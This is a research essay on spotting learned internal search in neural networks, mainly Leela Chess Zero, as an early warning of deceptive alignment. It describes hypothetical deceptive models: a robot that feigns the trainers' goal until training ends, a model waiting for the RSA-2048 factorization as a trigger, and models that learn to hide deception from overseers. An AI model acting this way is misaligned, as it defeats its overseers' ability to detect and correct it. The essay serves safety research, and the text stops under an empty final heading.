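# Finding Internal Search and Planning in Trained Networks as an Early Warning of Deception

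## Why look for search inside a network as a warning of deception?

Internal search is computation inside an artificial neural network that scores several candidate plans or actions and uses the scores to select one. Programmers have written search into software such as chess engines by hand for decades, but training might also produce it in a network whose builders never asked for it. Some researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) have suggested looking for it during training. They worry about deception, in which a model with goals of its own behaves well in training because good behaviour protects those goals. Behavioural tests are a poor defence against such a model, since it would pass them. A better defence might be to find a precursor, meaning a property that a model must acquire before it can deceive and that an inspector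 can look for earlier, and internal search is one candidate.

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The operations come in layers. An input, such as a board position or a stretch of text, enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Each layer transforms what it receives from the layers before it, and the last layer gives the output, such as a move or a probability for every possible next word. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers that the intermediate layers compute along the way are the network's activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, most layers also contain attention heads, which each carry information from one position in the input to another, such as from an earlier word to the current one.

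A training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, sets a network's weights. It runs the network on examples, scores the result, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward an agent collects by acting in an environment, and one attempt at the task is called an episode. The trainers choose the data and the scoring method, but they don't directly choose the computation the network learns, which is whatever happened to score well.

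That computation might involve the future in several ways, which discussions often conflate. A chess network could represent one likely continuation of the game and use it to choose its current move. This is look-ahead, which differs from internal search because it doesn't require comparing alternatives. "Planning" is used loosely for both. Neither implies that the network has a lasting goal, such as an outcome it would steer towards in situations very different from those in its training.

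### From search to deception

The argument linking search to deception comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition because it searches over weights. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because only its designer did any searching. Since the definition concerns a system's internal process, two networks could in principle give the same outputs while only one of them searches.

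If gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being a proposed opposite of "meta"). Gradient descent is the base optimizer, and the training score is the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search uses to rank its options. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is only one that produced good scores in training, so the two can differ without anyone noticing. For example, suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes, but they would lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

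Why would training produce a searcher at all? Many tasks give it no reason to. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly. The case for search rests on variety, and Hubinger and colleagues put it into a small model. They measure optimization power in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Suppose that an environment has N different instances, each of which demands its own policy, and that the base optimizer has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network's fixed responses, and must then spread them over all N instances. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a network that applies x bits of search to whichever instance comes up. Each instance then receives

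(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this sum largest. For a smooth f whose marginal cost rises, that happens where f′(x) = N, so training goes on investing in search until one more bit of it costs N bits to build. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 instances the best x is 5, and search supplies 5 of roughly 1,000 bits per instance. With 100 instances the best x is 50, out of 125. With 1,000 instances the whole budget goes into search, which gives 100 bits per instance where fixed responses alone would give 10.

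Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model, and it makes some generous assumptions, including that the difficulty of building a searcher does not depend on N. They also note that a limit on computing time favours answers worked out in advance over search, and that gradient descent can find a search algorithm only if the half-built versions already help. Still, the model gives a reason to expect search in networks that face very diverse tasks, which are the networks people most want to build.

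A mesa-optimizer is deceptively aligned when its objective differs from the trainers', and it represents the training objective as a fact about its situation and scores well on it so that training leaves its own objective alone. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the robot's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can alter the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training rewrites its objective, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice, nothing changes, and it can go to B in the remaining three, so its own objective favours going to A only while training can still alter it.

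The example depends on three conditions that Hubinger and colleagues regard as necessary for deception. The mesa-objective must extend across parameter updates, because otherwise the robot gains nothing by affecting what it will do after an update. The mesa-optimizer must also model the fact that a process is selecting it by some objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point, either because training ends or because of something it does, since otherwise it would have no reason to wait.

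Search comes first in this chain, before the long-range objective and the knowledge of training, partly because Hubinger and colleagues define deceptive alignment as a problem of mesa-optimizers, which are systems that search. Their ultimate concern is a system that pushes the world in a coherent but unsafe direction. Much of the value of search as a warning therefore depends on an assumption they make in a footnote, that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They add that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

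### A poor deceiver and its correction

Adversarial training is the natural first response to a model that might misbehave on rare inputs. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the model for them. Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which develops a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a case where this fails. RSA-2048 is a very large number published as a challenge to cryptographers, and nobody had found its two prime factors when Hubinger wrote. A deceptive model could behave well unless its input contains those factors. The adversary cannot construct such an input without factoring the number, but the model can recognise the factors with a single multiplication once somebody publishes them.

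Christiano's relaxation lets the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it. The description, called a pseudo-input, could be "an input that contains a factorization of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely such a situation is in deployment and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it, and training penalises the model accordingly. The overseer cannot make the second estimate by running the model, because the input does not exist yet, so that estimate has to come from the model's internals. Hubinger concluded that the approach had little chance without good tools for understanding those internals.

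The overseer in these schemes is usually a human who can consult the model, or an earlier copy of it, while judging it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two ways to use the overseer's judgement. The overseer can inspect the model at intervals, or the trainers can add the overseer's estimate of catastrophe to the training loss, so that gradient descent reduces it along with the ordinary error. Only the second is relaxed adversarial training.

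Including an overseer's judgment in the loss can itself make a model better at deceiving. Suppose a model already deceives, but badly enough that the overseer notices. Gradient descent makes small weight changes that improve the overseer's verdict. Making the model honest would improve it, but so would making the model better at deceiving, which may well take a smaller change. Either way, the overseer would stop noticing deception, so its verdicts would not distinguish the two outcomes.

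This is the main reason why Hubinger wanted to check for something other than deception, and he had more. A model that is not deceptive today may be deceptive after further training. A deceptive model works against the inspection. He also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory by which no general procedure can decide a nontrivial fact about the behaviour of every possible program. That seems to me-independent readers the weakest of his reasons, because

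 the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its forward pass. The others do not depend on it.

### What a precursor has to satisfy

In a research agenda that he drafted around 2020, Hubinger tried to keep training away from deceptive models altogether. The overseer checks an acceptability predicate, a condition chosen so that no model that meets it can be deceptive. Write S(M) if model M is safe in the narrow sense of not being deceptive, A(M) if it really meets the condition, and O(M) if the overseer judges that it does. Two requirements come first:

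- Basic acceptability: A(M) implies S(M). Every model that meets the condition is free of deception.
- Basic oversight: S(M) and O(M) together imply A(M). If the model is not deceptive, the overseer's approval is correct.

Basic oversight deliberately requires nothing of an overseer that faces a deceptive model, because the plan is never to need such an overseer. The two requirements leave five of the eight combinations of S, A and O.

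| Kind of model | Deceptive? | Meets the condition? | Overseer approves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | no | yes | yes |
| Wrongly rejected | no | yes | no |
| Unacceptable but harmless | no | no | no |
| Detectably deceptive | yes | no | no |
| Undetectably deceptive | yes | no | yes |

Training should stay among the effective models. The two harmless kinds that the overseer rejects form the buffer, and the two deceptive kinds form the danger zone. Hubinger then describes three paths on which training goes wrong.

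On the first path, a single update takes an effective model straight to undetectable deception, so the overseer never has occasion to object. Hubinger's buffer condition excludes this path by requiring that no single update lead from the effective models to the danger zone. The less often the overseer inspects the model, the wider the buffer must be. Hubinger warns that a buffer can seem to exist early in training, when the model's attempts at deception are clumsy and the overseer catches them all, and then vanish once the model is competent enough to hide its deception from the start.

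On the second path, the model first becomes deceptive in a way the overseer can detect. The overseer objects, and the resulting update makes the deception undetectable. Hubinger counts this as another breach of the buffer condition because detectable deception is already in the danger zone.

On the third path, training enters the buffer and the overseer objects, but the model becomes deceptive anyway. This violates the oversight gradient condition, which requires every update inside the buffer to lead away from the danger zone. Hubinger thinks it is reasonable to hope that this condition holds, since models in the buffer are not yet working against the overseer. Critics worried that training on the overseer's signal would produce models that only look acceptable. Hubinger answered that, before deception, this is ordinary overfitting, which he considered solvable.

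The scheme also needs training to start outside the danger zone. A randomly initialised network almost certainly does, since it contains no information about training. This is less certain for fine-tuning, which starts with a model that has already learned a great deal from text. Anthropic's 2025 plan for early systems of roughly human-expert ability starts with a pretrained model and relies on alignment audits at several points during fine-tuning to catch misalignment that may already be there.

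The last two conditions are performance competitiveness, which means that the best effective model is not much worse than the best non-deceptive model of any kind, and training competitiveness, which means that the checking does not make training much harder. The buffer condition makes performance competitiveness harder to meet, because a wide buffer excludes many harmless models.

A more basic objection is that there may be no single property to watch for. *Deep deceptiveness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as an AI system acquires general and flexible ways of thinking, these will tend to recombine into deception wherever deception is useful, even though none looks deceptive on its own. If that is right, the buffer is just general competence, and an overseer who rejected everything in it would reject most of what makes the system worth having.

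### Where the absence of search comes in

The 2019 post sketches two ways transparency tools might be used. In one, the most competitive models run coherent optimization. The overseer separates the model's picture of the world from its optimization procedure and its objective, then checks whether the objective is the right one. In the other, which Hubinger calls "pure world model transparency", competitive models do not need to optimize, and the tools verify "no internal optimization". Developers would train a network purely to predict, and inspectors would confirm that it had not learned an optimization procedure. People would then choose actions themselves, using tools that let them read the network's picture of the world. Hubinger worried that this might not keep up with other approaches.

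The later agenda preferred a different predicate, with myopia as the leading candidate. Hubinger's 2020 overview describes myopia in terms of how a model chooses its output. A myopic model applies a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer that a person with AI assistance would give, while a non-myopic model chooses its output based on the consequences. Myopia removes the first of the three conditions for deceptive alignment, because a model whose objective doesn't extend to later episodes gains nothing by behaving well now and defecting afterwards. A myopic model could still use search, for example by comparing thousands of candidate answers to find the one closest to its standard.

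A check for search is therefore stricter than the check Hubinger came to favour, and it meets some of his conditions better than others. It seems to leave a wide buffer, because a network that has just begun to search still lacks a long-range objective and any knowledge of its training, provided that search, the objective and the knowledge develop one after another. It is less certain to meet the condition of basic acceptability, because a network might pass the check and still deceive if many learned habits could add up to a coherent goal without explicit search. Banning search could also rule out many capable networks, depending on how common search is among them. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that games like chess and Go may be adequately solvable only with something like a tree search, in which case a ban would rule out networks that are good at them.

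Basic oversight also needs an inspector who can recognise search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general and precise definition of an optimizer, which would make it hard to say whether any given network was one. So before judging whether search is a good thing to check for, we need to settle what would count as finding it.

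## What counts as search inside a network, and how is it tested?

Researchers who report search, planning or look-ahead inside a network may be making claims of very different strength. Take a chess network that sacrifices a knight and gives checkmate with a rook on its next turn. Somebody who has looked inside it might claim any of five things:

1. Representation: the activations contain information about a future step, such as the square from which the rook will give mate.
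2. Use: that information affects the move the network chooses now.
3. Comparison: the network represents several possible futures, and its choice depends on more than one of them.
4. Scoring: the network ranks those futures by an objective that it represents internally, such as checkmate.
5. Replacement: somebody can swap that objective for another, and the same machinery then finds moves that serve the new one.

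Representation and use together make look-ahead. Internal search needs comparison, plus a score of some kind to choose by.

The 2019 definition of an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues requires a system to compare options and score them against an explicitly represented objective. The options can be outputs as well as plans, so the system does not have to plan ahead. For example, a network that scored fifty translations of a sentence against an internal standard of quality would qualify. The definition also does not require the network to keep working if somebody changes its objective.

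The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but a system can satisfy a stronger item without satisfying every weaker one. A thermostat with a dial represents its target explicitly, and anyone can replace the target by turning the dial, but the thermostat does not compare options. A maze-running network might likewise store a location and head towards it by a fixed rule. Moving the stored location would redirect the network, which would be good evidence that its target can be replaced but no evidence that it compares options.

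### Is search the right thing to define?

Alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 definition. He thinks "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process, such as gradient descent on a network's weights, can construct any candidate, find out how good it is and try another, and only its final output matters. A control process gets one path through the world, and every decision along it counts. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by a formula, without trying out alternatives. The 2019 definition counts only selection, so under it the missile has no goal, even though it represents an objective and works out how to reach it. A chess program belongs to both kinds, since it must play each real game well and does so by running an internal search.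 Demski suspects that systems become agent-like before they reach that point.

Demski's distinction between search and control matters for deception. He argues that a controller with no search inside might still push hard in a harmful direction, but probably not through explicitly planned deception. He adds that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident of this. If he is right, search is a reasonable warning sign of planned deception but a poor one of misalignment in general. He also doubts that the border between search and control is sharp, because any clever search must decide which candidate to examine next and can't recover the computation it spends on a bad one, which makes that decision a control problem.

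Others agree that search is what to look for but doubt that anyone knows what it would look like. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) starts with an image classifier, which narrows a huge range of possible pictures to one label, layer by layer. Hardly anybody means that by internal optimization, so narrowing possibilities is not enough to count as search. Familiar search algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them and refine the set, but people rarely solve problems by listing candidates. The paper describes two shortcuts that a trained network might also take, either of which would hide its search from an inspector.

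A network could shorten its search by compressing the search space. Strong chess players remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but this advantage mostly disappears when the pieces are placed at random. They seem to store familiar groups of pieces as single units, and they use concepts, such as a pin, that don't depend on exact squares. A network with similar units and concepts could search over combinations of them without any of its candidates looking like a sequence of moves. The better the compression, the less structure remains in the activations to distinguish a candidate from noise.

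The other shortcut is to search over constraints. A chess player might look for threats first, since every good plan must deal with them. Someone planning a long journey can settle on a flight and a trip to the airport before thinking much about the exact destination. This kind of search compares threats or bottlenecks, so an inspector who looks only for complete candidate plans would miss it.

NicholasKees and janus also give a reason to expect some order inside a general-purpose searcher. A system that must search for many different things can't have the target built into its search procedure, so it has to take the target as an input. Such a system is retargetable, meaning that its goal can change while the rest of the system keeps working. Even a network trained towards a single goal might benefit from this design if it breaks problems into subproblems, each with its own target. In hand-written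 algorithms the target is easy to find. It is a coordinate in A*, a standard route-finding method, and a function that evaluates positions in Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use. NicholasKees and janus write that nobody knows what form the target takes in learned search.

Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, tried to write a definition that would cover all of this. The paper first lists steps that a search might include, such as generating, eliminating, scoring, merging and splitting options. Some steps are interchangeable, since merging two options has the same effect as modifying one and eliminating the other. Algorithms also combine the steps very differently. Binary search starts with every option and discards half of them each time, while gradient descent keeps adjusting a single option. Hudson ended up defining search as a process that generates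 options for actions, outcomes or intermediate points, revises them repeatedly and ends with one action. This definition covered everything that could reasonably count as search, but Hudson called it useless because it gives an inspector nothing specific to look for. A narrow definition could miss some of the ways a network might search. Hudson fell back on looking for single steps, such as evaluation, and watching how they build up over training.

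Hudson's other doubt is a more serious problem for the warning scheme. Many of the processes that fit the definition do not imply that the network has an overall goal. An inspector could therefore find search and still learn nothing about what the network would pursue elsewhere, which is what the inspection is meant to reveal.

### The rival explanation: stored heuristics

A chess network might play well without looking ahead. It may instead have learned thousands of rules that depend only on the current position, such as "a knight that attacks two valuable pieces at once is usually good". Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, take this possibility seriously, partly because earlier work suggests that networks of the type they study tend to add up the results of many shallow computations.

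NicholasKees and janus give the example of a short program that could replace a memorised book of chess openings by looking through the consequences of each move, though it would take more computation to run. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of search fit into one forward pass. Hudson concludes from this limit that a network can only approximate an open-ended search, and must do so with a series of heuristics, so the question "search or heuristics?" has no clear answer. That seems right as a point about terminology, but the difference still matters in practice, because rules that react to familiar patterns should fail when a pattern appears without its usual consequence, while a computation that works out consequences should detect the change. The tests below are useful to the extent that they can distinguish these two cases.

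### Probes: is the future represented?

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one fact from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs where the fact is known and records the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these records and tests it on the others, without changing the network. To test whether a network represents a future step, the researcher would train the probe to read that step, such as the move a chess network will make next turn or a word a language model will write several words later.

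A probe's high score means little without a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One baseline is the same probe trained on an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are random. Random layers still carry information about the input, and probes often recover a surprising amount of it. Only the margin over the untrained copy reflects what training added.

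A probe can also memorise its labels, and *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for this. In a control task, the researcher gives each word a random label and trains the probe on those labels, which it can learn only by memorising. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 92% on real labels and 88% on random ones has a selectivity of 4 points, which is weaker evidence that the activations encode the real labels than scores of 80% and 35% would be. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, tend to be selective, while more complicated probes tend not to be.

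Complicated probes are an especially serious problem when they are used to predict future events. The best continuation of a chess game follows from the current position, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute it itself from any activations that encode that position. The probe's success would then not show whether the network had also computed the continuation.

Even a simple, selective probe shows only that the information is present. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's training data so that a certain property could not help with the task, yet a probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations. NicholasKees and janus worry that one study's probe for "king safety" in a chess system might have picked up something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces left on the board. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026)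 gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but producing them takes no planning.

Methods that don't use a classifier have the same limits. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates the mutual information between a model's computation before it starts writing and the words it writes later, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In path-finding tasks, this stayed high well into the output. This is evidence that the model represents information about its later words, but a further experiment would be needed to show that it uses that information.

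### Patching: does the future affect the present choice?

To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and watch the output. One method, activation patching, replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, but overwrites the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that place carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating this for every layer and word shows where the information travels.

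The choice of the other input determines what the experiment tests. If the saved activations come from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence, the map shows where the model keeps track of language. To test for look-ahead, an experimenter wants two chess positions that a shallow rule would treat nearly alike but that call for different moves once the later moves are worked out. Otherwise patching will find every part of the network that reacts to the difference between the positions, including parts that have nothing to do with look-ahead.

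Patching can run in two directions. In noising, the network processes the original input and the researcher replaces some of its activations with those from the altered input. If the original behaviour breaks, the replaced activations were necessary for it. In denoising, the network processes the altered input and the researcher inserts activations from the original. If the original behaviour returns, the inserted activations were sufficient to restore it.

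Heimersheim and Nanda show how noising and denoising can disagree. Suppose a network picks the right move if either of two attention heads passes on information about the rook's future square. Noising one head has no effect because the other still works, so the experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Denoising either head restores the move and reveals both. If the network needs both heads, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. Real networks also contain backup components that become active when another component fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, which made the original component look less important than it was.

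Researchers usually measure the effect of a patch in log-odds. If a network gives a move probability p, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

Jenner and colleagues found that patching the activations on one future square lowered the log-odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. For a move with a probability of 50%, which has log-odds of 0, a drop of that size would lower the probability to about 13%. The new odds would be e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, and the probability 0.153 / 1.153.

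A move that starts at 90% has odds of 9. Multiplying them by the same 0.153 gives 1.37, or a probability of 58%. A move that starts at 99% falls only to about 94%. The same change therefore lowers the probability by 37, 32 or 5 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer log scales for this reason. The parts of a transformer add their contributions to a running total, so a part that adds a fixed amount has a fixed effect on a log scale, but its effect on the probability depends on what the other parts have added.

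Log-odds results can still be hard to interpret. An average of 1.88 could come from a moderate effect in every position or a very large effect in a few. A patch can also lower the log-odds simply by damaging the network, so experimenters need to patch unrelated places for comparison. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), found that changing the measure or the method of corrupting the input could change an experiment's apparent result.

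Patching can also miss information whose effects are spread across many parts of a network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes found information about the opponent's moves, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network used it. Either the network did not use the information, or its effects were spread across too many components for one patch to disrupt.

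### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component, for example by setting its activations to zero, to see what it contributed. It is convenient because it needs no second input, but it is also cruder. Zeroing part of the network as it processes the Colosseum sentence could disrupt its handling of the landmark, the language or the grammar, and the output would not reveal which. Zero also has no special meaning inside a network. As *reward-lens* (2026) warns, zeroing can push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive, so a collapse in the output may only reflect those abnormal inputs. Replacing the component's activations with their average over many inputs is somewhat gentler. A good ablation experiment also removes comparable components to check that the effect is specific to the one being tested.

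Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations to encourage a behaviour, or subtracts it to suppress one. A researcher might find a direction linked to the word "rabbit", subtract it while a language model is writing, and see whether the sentence changes. If it does, the direction can influence the output. This doesn't show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, since a strong enough push along many other directions would also change the output.

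Steering is most informative when the experimenter predicts a specific set of changes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) looks for an internal feature that encodes a future word, suppresses it, and checks whether both that word and the words leading up to it change. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* requires that a representation of the planned word cause the model both to produce that word later and to write a context in which it fits. For example, a model planning to write "owl" has to write "an" first, while a model planning to write "hawk" would write "a".

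The condition about context is the more important of the two. A representation could have no effect on the output until the word's turn came, in which case it would influence a later choice but not the present one. That doesn't count as use.

Each kind of intervention can mislead, so agreement among several is stronger evidence than a large effect in one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes evidence for a mechanism as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the mechanism preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples that the researchers had not used. Even results that fit this pattern may not rule out the stored-heuristics explanation. If patching the rook's future square ruins a chess network's move, the square's activations matter, but they might encode "this square is weakly defended", which is a fact about the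 present, rather than "the rook will give mate here". Researchers therefore need probes to test what the activations contain and interventions to test whether they matter, and both have to target the same place.

### Attribution graphs

Patching requires a guess about what to change, and attribution graphs help generate those guesses. An attribution graph maps which internal features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built these graphs at Anthropic for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

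The researchers train a second set of components to reproduce the output of the network's neuron layers, using features that are mostly inactive on any given input and that people can often label. Substituting these features for the neurons gives a replacement model. On the 18-layer model, the largest replacement predicted the same next word as the original for half of a varied set of prompts. For the prompt under study, the researchers then add correction terms so that the outputs match exactly, and hold fixed which words the attention heads read from. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, and those contributions are the arrows of the graph. A graph may have millions of arrows, so the researchers discard the weak ones. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of 10 while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

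In one example, the model had to complete the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path promoted its word's initial, and the three paths joined in a feature for writing "DAG".

The graph describes the replacement, which may reach the same output as the original network by a different route, so the graph's arrows are hypotheses about the original. The researchers test them by perturbing features in the original network. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Discrepancies grew over successive layers. Groups outside Anthropic have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

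Attribution graphs have three gaps that matter for the question of search. First, they do not explain why attention heads read from the places they do. When a model was asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it answered "B", and the graph traced the answer back to the letter B without showing how the model had picked out 1945. Second, the correction terms, which have no interpretation, sometimes account for nearly everything. Third, the graphs normally show only active features, although Ameisen and colleagues found cases where a suppressed feature was the key to the model's behaviour. If a network considers two moves and suppresses one, the graph may show the path to the chosen move and no sign of the other.

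### Testing for comparison, scoring and replacement

Most experiments of the kinds above bear on representation and use. Comparison is harder to test because the researcher must find the options that the network did not choose. Jenner and colleagues kept only chess puzzles that the network solved, since for those they knew which line of play to look for, and they say they did not test whether the network compares several lines. A test would need to find at least two incompatible futures in the same forward pass, rather than one in some positions and the other in different positions. Activations that are ambiguous between the two futures would not be enough, because a network that is merely unsure might also produce them. Intervening on the losing option would give more convincing evidence. If the network compares options, making the losing option's outcome look sufficiently better should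 switch the network's choice to it, and a smaller improvement should leave the choice unchanged.

To count as search, a network must score its options by applying an objective to them. Producing scores is not enough, since every chess network of this kind ends by giving a probability to each legal move, and a language model does the same for each possible next word. Those probabilities could come from habit, with a move scoring well because it resembles good moves from training. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could leave the candidate move alone and change only the activations that register its result. If the score changes, that is evidence for an objective. The evidence would be stronger if the same machinery scored many different candidates, but this may not happen in a transformer. NicholasKees and janus point out that a transformer's layers don't share weights, so a network that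 needs to evaluate positions at several depths has to learn a separate evaluator for each.

Behaviour can't show whether a network searches internally. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the goal an ideal observer would infer from a system's behaviour, and arguably every system has one. A network that consistently wins at chess has winning as its behavioural objective, whether it represents that goal internally or only applies learned heuristics.

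A researcher tests replacement by finding the activations that seem to hold the goal, overwriting them and checking whether the network competently pursues the new goal. If adding a direction to its activations makes a maze-running network turn right more often, it may only have gained a bias towards the right. If it instead takes different turns in different mazes and reaches the new location in each, it has some goal-directed machinery that can be given a new target. Even then, the machinery may only work with one sort of target, such as locations, and a network with replacement but no comparison would still resemble the thermostat.

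### What a failure to find search means

Negative results on every test would not prove that a network doesn't search. *Excess Separability* (2026), drawing on Belinkov's survey, says that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the point where the researcher looked. It may be readable one layer later, or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Belinkov notes that researchers have often taken a poor probe result to mean that the information is absent. Patching can also fail because backup components compensate or because the effects are spread over many places.

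NicholasKees and janus make this point more generally. An experiment meant to show whether a network proposes candidates tests whether it proposes them in a format the method can detect. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the network proposes none. A positive result can also mislead, since something other than candidates might satisfy the test.

An overseer who wants to certify that a network contains no search depends heavily on negative results, and missing a search that is there is the more dangerous mistake. Testing the tools on networks that certainly do search can make negative results more informative. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning network whose designers built a tree search into its computation. If an inspector's methods can't find the search there, their failure to find one in other networks is very little evidence that none exists.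 If they can, a negative result elsewhere is some evidence, but only against search that resembles the kind people build. Search that emerges in training might operate on threats, bottlenecks or compressed ideas that no hand-built example contains.

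## Do chess networks look ahead?

Chess is a convenient place to test for look-ahead because a strong engine can work out the best line of play in most positions, so an inspector knows which future moves to look for. The chess network that researchers have studied most closely belongs to Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine. Leela's search program runs outside the network, so any planning inside the network must have come from training.

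### A chess engine without its search

In tournaments, Leela runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to assess each new position. The network's policy output gives a probability for every legal move, and its value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Jenner and colleagues removed the tree search and took each move from the policy output of a single forward pass. The network still plays well. A bot using only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network has earned ratings above 2600 on Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

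The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one position for each of the 64 squares, whereas a language model has one for each word or word fragment. Every layer holds a separate list of activations for each square, and attention heads carry information between squares. Chess players name a square by its column and row, so h4 is the fourth square of the h column. The network scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares involved in those moves.

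The network was trained to predict, in one forward pass, the move favoured by a tree search that an earlier network had guided. It could do so by approximating the search or by learning which moves searches usually favour in similar positions. Chess probably rewards look-ahead more than most tasks do, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge.

### Finding positions that need look-ahead

Many chess moves need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues had to find positions where shallow rules fail. They started with 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation for both sides. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

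They then ran a much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters, on the same puzzles. They kept only puzzles in which the weak network gave each of the solver's correct moves a probability of at most 10% and the full network gave each at least 50%. They also required the weak network to assign a high probability to the opponent's reply, so that there would be one clear continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

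This filter made the results cleaner but less representative. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a piece the solver has sacrificed. The effects described below are weaker in puzzles without this feature. Jenner added in comments on his online write-up that the mechanisms seem to be much rarer in random positions.

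### One sacrifice, layer by layer

Jenner and colleagues follow an example through the network. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. The capture opens the h column in front of Black's king, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 for checkmate.

Activation patching requires a second position, so Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn. They kept changes that pushed the full network's probability for the original best move below 10% but hardly affected the weak network's. In the example, the two boards differ at h6. A pawn there would stand between the rook on h4 and the king, so the sacrifice would lose a knight for nothing.

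The researchers copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, copying had the largest effect at h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the late layers, the largest effect was at g6, where the output stage reads the knight move's score. Both results are expected. But in the middle layers, the largest effect was at h4, where the rook will land two moves later. The network's design does not require information about h6 to pass through h4 to reach g6.

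The pattern held across the puzzles. The 1.88 drop in log-odds mentioned earlier is the average effect of patching the third move's target square in layer 10. As a demanding comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues did not find a similar trace of the opponent's reply, and they are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or the patch may not have hurt because missing the opponent's best reply would not make the network rate the first move lower.

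### How the information reaches the current move

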